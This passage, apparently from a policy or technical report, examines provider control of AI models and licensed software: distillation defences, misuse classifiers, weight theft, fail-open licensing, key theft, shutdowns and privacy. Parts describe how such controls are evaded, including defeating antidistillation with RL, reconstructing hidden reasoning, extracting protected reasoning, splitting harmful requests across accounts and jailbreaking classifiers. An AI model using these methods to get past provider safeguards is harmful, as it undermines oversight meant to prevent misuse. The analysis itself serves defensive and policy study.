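Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out another unrealistic assumption. Researchers usually test the copier's model straight after distillation, but a serious competitor would keep training it. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They used two strengths of the defense, which reduced the provider's model's accuracy by about 10% and 30%.

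| Copier's model and stage of training | No distillation | Distillation, no defence | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 38.0% | 34.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | 40.3% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12.1% | 18.5% | 17.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 24.3% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics tests. With the Qwen model, the defence had no remaining effect after reinforcement learning. But by then the model did almost as well without distillation, so this is weak evidence that the defence failed to protect anything valuable.

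The defence partly worked with the Llama model, so the title of Javaheri and colleagues' paper is too strong. A copier who trained on the defended answers got a worse model than one who skipped distillation. The researchers suggest that this may just be the effect of learning from a worse teacher, but they acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work.

Javaheri and colleagues' second experiment is more worrying for providers because it concerns a widely used defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, since the full version is especially useful for training other models. The researchers had a weak model expand such summaries into plausible full reasoning, then trained the Llama model on the result.

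One experiment used an open model, which allowed a comparison between the method and training on the original reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model scored about 22% on the two harder tests with either kind of training, compared with 16% with no distillation. On the easiest test, the method did much worse than training on the original reasoning, 36.7% against 48.7%, though a second round of training closed that gap. The method also worked about as well as training on the full reasoning for two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For a third, Gemini Flash 3.6, there was no full reasoning to compare.

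They got the full reasoning of the two hosted models through another weakness. The providers send customers the reasoning in a protected form that customers can attach to later requests. Panfilov and colleagues had already found that a weaker model from the same family could reveal the protected reasoning.

The copiers' models in these experiments had at most 3 billion weights, and all the tests were in mathematics, so the results don't show how much a large company would gain from distilling the best current models. They do suggest that changing individual answers is an unreliable defence, because an answer that helps a customer usually also helps a copier. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in examining large groups of related requests, but this is difficult to do in real time when the requests come from many accounts.

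### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

Providers have a similar difficulty recognizing harmful requests. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to fix them or exploit them, and the wording of the request can be the same in both cases. According to Anthropic, the method in the Amazon report was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws.

A provider can set its classifier to block any doubtful request, but because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests will be harmless.

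Anthropic deliberately accepts many such mistakes. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only fairly safe material. Anthropic says that when the model returned, no one had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It expects that someone eventually will, and doubts that any provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

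Someone can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and send them from different accounts. The provider may still be able to connect the accounts through its logs. Anthropic, for example, noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Linking accounts works best against people who are careless or need a lot of answers. A criminal who needs only a few answers from each account leaves much less evidence.

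### Stealing the weights from the provider

Hosting gives the provider control over a model only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief with a complete copy could run the model without an account and without the provider's classifiers or logging. The provider could not recall the copy, just as it could not recall an open-weight model.

RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known study of this risk, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, including breaking into the provider's computers, bribing employees and getting into the building. It also defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

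A company that serves millions of customers would find it very difficult to reach the highest level of security, because the model weights have to be on machines that constantly answer outside requests. When Anthropic announced stronger security for its weights in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

One measure Anthropic announced was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit relies on answers being much smaller than the weights. A server that sends ten answers a second, each about four kilobytes, sends only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need about 58 days to send out a 200-gigabyte model. The limit has to apply to each machine separately, because 1,000 such servers together send out 200 gigabytes of answers in under an hour and a half. It also doesn't prevent an employee from carrying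 out a disk that holds the weights.

The provider can still guard its own building, so TEEs are more useful here than on a customer's premises.

### Power and privacy

The same controls give whoever runs the server a great deal of power over everyone else. A company could refuse customers for commercial or political reasons, and those customers would have no copy of the model to run instead.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require AI companies to give outside researchers access. He also suggests an independent organisation that would host many developers' models and decide on access by published standards. This would also help university groups and small companies, which may not be able to afford their own secure hosting.

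He also doubts that giving everyone the weights would spread power evenly. He argues that if handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones with legal authority to arrest people, and that an employee can't use an AI surveillance system on their boss just because the software is free. He concedes that the subject needs more discussion. His examples are also selective, since free software for translation or programming may well help people with little money more than it helps large companies.

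The Fable 5 order complicates Shevlane's reply, because outside control makes hosting more accountable only if the outside body is also accountable. A government overruled a company, as he recommends, but it gave few reasons, and its order affected people in many countries who had no vote in the United States. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent and fair process.

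Privacy is harder to protect through better rules, because a provider that looks for misuse has to examine what its customers write. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this is a real disadvantage with customers. Shevlane says monitoring can respect privacy but leaves open how to achieve this in practice.

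## Outages, compromised servers and shutdowns

Customers who comply with a server connection requirement can lose the use of software that they have paid for and that would otherwise work. The server may fail, an intruder may take it over, or the provider may shut it down. These problems mainly affect honest customers, because people who have removed the requirement avoid most of them.

### How much use an outage costs

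Suppose a provider's server is up 99.9% of the time and a customer's network is up 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently. Software that fails closed stops working whenever it can't reach the server, so it needs both:

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994005

The software is therefore unavailable for about 0.6% of the year, or 52.5 hours. Someone who uses it for 2,000 working hours a year would lose about 12 of them.

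Most of this loss comes from the network, which would account for 43.8 hours a year even if the server never failed. If the provider improved its server to 99.99% availability, the customer would still lose 44.7 hours a year.

A second server reduces downtime less than it would if the two servers failed independently, because providers usually run the same code on both, and a mistake in that code can stop them together. Two independent servers that are each up 99.9% of the time should both be down for only about 32 seconds a year.

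The length of each outage matters as well as the total. A program that can run for four hours without contact would keep running through thirteen separate four-hour outages, which add up to 52 hours, but would lose 48 hours in a single 52-hour outage.

### The failures of August 2007 and March 2010

Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's system for checking whether a copy of Windows was legitimate. On 24 August 2007, Microsoft staff accidentally put unfinished code on its live servers, which rejected genuine copies of Windows XP and Windows Vista for about 19 hours. Vista users whose copies failed the check lost some features, including the more elaborate graphics. Microsoft said fewer than 12,000 machines were affected.

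Alex Kochis, who managed the system, wrote on its official blog that staff had reversed the change within half an hour. That fixed activation for new copies, but checks on existing copies kept failing, and Microsoft didn't have the monitoring to notice.

Kochis also insisted that this was not an outage, because the system accepted every copy as genuine if it couldn't reach the servers. He had a point, but failing open protects customers only when the servers can't be reached, not when they return a wrong result. If Microsoft had disconnected its servers, the system would have accepted the affected customers' copies.

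Ubisoft's *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5* wouldn't run if they couldn't reach the company's servers. On Sunday 7 March 2010, an attack on those servers limited access to both games from 2:30 p.m. to 9 p.m. Paris time. Ubisoft said 95% of players noticed nothing, but the others couldn't start a game they had bought. Because every copy depended on the same servers, the attackers could lock players out without touching their computers.

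### Why failing open gives up control

Software that fails open keeps running when it can't reach its server, so it spares customers the 52 hours. But the client can't distinguish a broken connection from one that its owner has blocked, since no reply arrives in either case. Anyone can therefore escape the control by blocking the connection, without altering the program or forging a signature.

Web browsers had the same problem. They used to check with the issuer of a website's security certificate whether the certificate had been revoked, and most connected anyway if they got no reply. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, argued that these checks did little good, because an attacker able to impersonate a website could usually block the reply. Google's Chrome browser stopped making most of these checks.

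Failing open also changes the effect of an attack on the server. The attack on Ubisoft stopped paying customers from playing, but if the games had failed open, it would have disabled their copy protection instead. If an AI model fails open and its provider relies on the server to stop dangerous uses, an attacker could remove that control from every customer's copy at once.

Whether software should stop working when it cannot reach its server depends on whether an outage or unauthorised use would do more harm. A hospital that uses a model to read scans may suffer more from an outage than the provider would from a few unpaid licences. The provider of a model that could help with serious attacks should probably accept the outages.

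### Stolen keys and faulty licence software

In designs that use signed replies or licence tokens, the client accepts anything signed with the provider's private key. Someone who steals that key can give permission to anyone, for as long as they like, and unaltered clients will accept it. The provider then has to put a new public key into every client and make the clients reject the old one. Clients that never install the update will still accept forged permissions, and offline customers lose their genuine tokens along with the forged ones.

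A theft of this kind came to light in 2023. Intruders whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, which let them read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Login tokens rely on a signature in the same way that software licences do.

An attacker doesn't need the signing key if the software checks signatures badly. In September 2020, the security company Claroty disclosed six flaws in CodeMeter, a licence-management program from Wibu-Systems that many makers of industrial equipment include with their products. One flaw let an attacker forge certain licence files. Another, which got the maximum severity score of 10, could let an attacker on the network crash the program or take control of the machine.

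Wibu-Systems released fixes, but a factory's owner first had to know that another company's product contained CodeMeter. An intruder could get into the factory's systems through a program that the owner needed only to meet a supplier's licensing terms.

### Hostile updates

Many providers also use a server connection to deliver updates, and an intruder who corrupts the updates can reach every customer who installs them. This happened to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Intruders got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code before the company signed it. Customers began downloading the corrupted updates in March 2020, and nobody exposed the operation until December.

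Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised SolarWinds updates. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, went on to spy on a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They didn't need to steal SolarWinds' signing key, because the company itself signed the updates containing their code. The signature correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds, so checking it didn't reveal the malicious code.

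Code mobility depends on the same kind of trust as Orion did, although Orion was not a licensing system. In ASPIRE's design, the client runs whatever blocks of code the server sends, so an intruder who controlled the server could run code on customers' machines without waiting for the next update. A server that returns only a signed yes or no is safer in this respect. An intruder could use it to shut customers out, but couldn't run code on their machines unless the client had a flaw like CodeMeter's.

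### *The Crew* and Stop Killing Games

Ubisoft's 2014 racing game *The Crew* required a connection to the company's servers, even for solo play. Ubisoft stopped selling the game in December 2023 and shut down the servers at the end of March 2024, after which no copy worked, including those on disc. In September 2025, fans released a server emulator that made the game playable again.

The closure led Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, to start a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Supporters then petitioned the European Commission for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. A publisher could comply without running servers forever, by removing the connection requirement or letting players run their own servers. Root.cz's *Iniciativa Stop Killing Games neuspěla s návrhem zákona u Evropské komise* puts the number of signatures at 1.3 million.

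The Commission turned them down on 16 June 2026. It called a legal duty disproportionate and cited intellectual property, confidential business information, publishers' costs and security risks in games that nobody maintains. According to The Brussels Times' *EU faces tension over videogame ‘end-of-life’ rules as players demand change*, the Commission also pointed to existing consumer law. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, said players should get appropriate reimbursement if a game closes earlier than its contract states or than they could reasonably expect.

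That offers little to someone who bought *The Crew* at its release and played it for nine years, since a publisher can argue that nine years is a reasonable life for a game, and a refund doesn't bring the game back. The Commission's point about cost is stronger for existing games, whose servers may contain other companies' software, than for new ones. A publisher that knows it must eventually provide an offline version can design for it from the start. Maxis needed more than six months to give *SimCity* an offline mode, partly because it hadn't designed the game to have one.

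Mondaq's *European Commission Stops Short Of Imposing Mandatory Requirements* lists three things the Commission promised to do by the end of 2026: hold talks on a voluntary industry code, work to raise consumers' awareness of their rights, and report on how the EU's digital content law is working. The British government had also said in a November 2025 debate that it had no plans to change consumer law on disabling games. The campaigners now want the European Parliament to add their proposal to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, though Gameranx's *Stop Killing Games Campaign Faces Huge Setback After EU Rejects Policy Proposal* predicts that the outcome will take months or even years.

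### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic argued in court over whether the company could disable a model it had already supplied to the military. The Department of Defense had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. The company's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

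Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He was worried partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government added in a court filing that Anthropic might act if it felt the military was crossing its "red lines", according to AFP's report in Dawn, *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*.

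Anthropic answered that it had no technical way to do this. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that once the company handed the model to the department or a contractor, it could not access the model, change it or shut it down. It also could not see what the department typed. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using.

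The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

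On 27 August, the district court set the designation aside. It reasoned that many of the department's software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that the government had given no real basis for suspecting that Anthropic planned to. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Hegseth had also used a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic under that law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", while the law before the district court covers sabotage by an "adversary". The majority held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't go on using models "trapped in amber".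 It therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

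If Claude Gov had needed to renew a licence token every day, Michael's original fear would have been well founded, because Anthropic could have stopped the model by declining to renew the token. An army has good reason to refuse software on those terms, but refusing weakens the supplier's control over how the software is used. Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in writing, and it could not see whether the department was obeying them.

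A customer with its own copy still depends on the supplier for improvements, which is the sensible part of the majority's reasoning. Testing each new version reduces the risk, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances they didn't try. The customer can also keep the old version while it looks for another supplier. Someone using a hosted model, or a local copy that must check in with a server, may not have that option.

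### What check-ins reveal

Even a check-in that contains no documents or prompts gives the provider a time and an internet address, which usually reveals a rough location. If check-ins also include a licence number and a machine identifier, a series of them can show when someone works, when they travel and how many machines their employer has. For example, if a law firm uses Microsoft's containers to process contracts, Microsoft could tell from the containers' usage reports which nights the firm worked late.

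Encryption hides the contents of a check-in from outsiders, but it doesn't normally hide which company's server the machine is contacting, so whoever runs the network can often work out what software is on the machine. The provider's records are also worth stealing, because they list its customers and their machines.

Customers may object to software contacting its maker even if the data it sends seems harmless. In June 2006, users discovered that a part of Windows Genuine Advantage was contacting Microsoft every day. Microsoft explained that the contact let it switch the program off if something went wrong, but it hadn't told users about this clearly, and some called the program spyware. Microsoft soon removed the daily contact.

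A provider can leave monitoring data with the customer. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the system can't block anything. This protects the customer's secrets and means that only the customer can act on a high score.

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s, are another way to protect privacy. The customer disguises a batch of tokens, the server signs them without seeing them, and the customer removes the disguise. When the customer later uses a token, the server can verify its own signature but can't tell whose token it is. The provider loses some control, because it can't cancel one customer's remaining tokens or detect that twenty people are sharing them. The customer's internet address can still identify them.

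### Precautions and their costs

Providers can reduce the damage from outages with a grace period, during which the software keeps working without contact. Like a longer token lifetime, a grace period also gives customers whose access has been withdrawn, and anyone who blocks the connection, more time to use the software. A provider could set the period separately for each customer, giving a vetted hospital thirty days and an unknown buyer an hour. This requires the provider to vet customers, and an unknown buyer with an unreliable network would lose use of the software whenever an outage lasted more than an hour.

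Requiring several parties to sign each permission makes a stolen key less useful. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, each is reachable 99% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief. If all these events are independent, the number of signatures that the client demands has the following effects:

| Signatures required | Time without service | Chance that thieves can forge a permission |
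|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | Almost none | 4.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 | About 5 minutes a year | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All 5 | About 18 days a year | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring signatures from three of five organisations is the best compromise here, and it also stops any one organisation from cutting a customer off. However, all five have to run secure servers and agree on whom to approve. Failures are also less independent in practice than in the table, especially if all five buy the same software. Extra signatures would not have saved SolarWinds' customers if every signer had approved the same corrupted file. Each signer would have needed to build the program separately from the source code and compare the results.

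Key escrow protects customers against a provider that goes bankrupt or loses interest. The provider deposits the decryption key, or the server's code, with an independent agent, who releases it if an event defined in the contract occurs. The definition has to be precise, because a provider and its customers may disagree about whether a service has ended. Someone also has to check that the deposit still works with the latest version of the software. The agent becomes another target for thieves, though the provider can divide the key among several agents so that none can use it alone.

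An end-of-life release removes the connection requirement, either through a final update or by giving customers software to run their own server. Ubisoft took the first approach with *The Crew 2*, adding an offline mode in 2025 while the game still had players. Producing the release costs money when the product earns little, and a company that has collapsed can't do it, so the safest plan is to prepare the release in advance and put it in escrow.

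For a game, the main difficulty with a final release that drops the server requirement is the work involved. Releasing the key to an AI model's encrypted weights, however, in effect turns every customer's copy into an open-weight model. A provider that added the requirement to prevent misuse can hardly promise to remove it, unless the model has become harmless by then. The most it can honestly offer is a guaranteed period of service, with enough notice for customers to move their work elsewhere.
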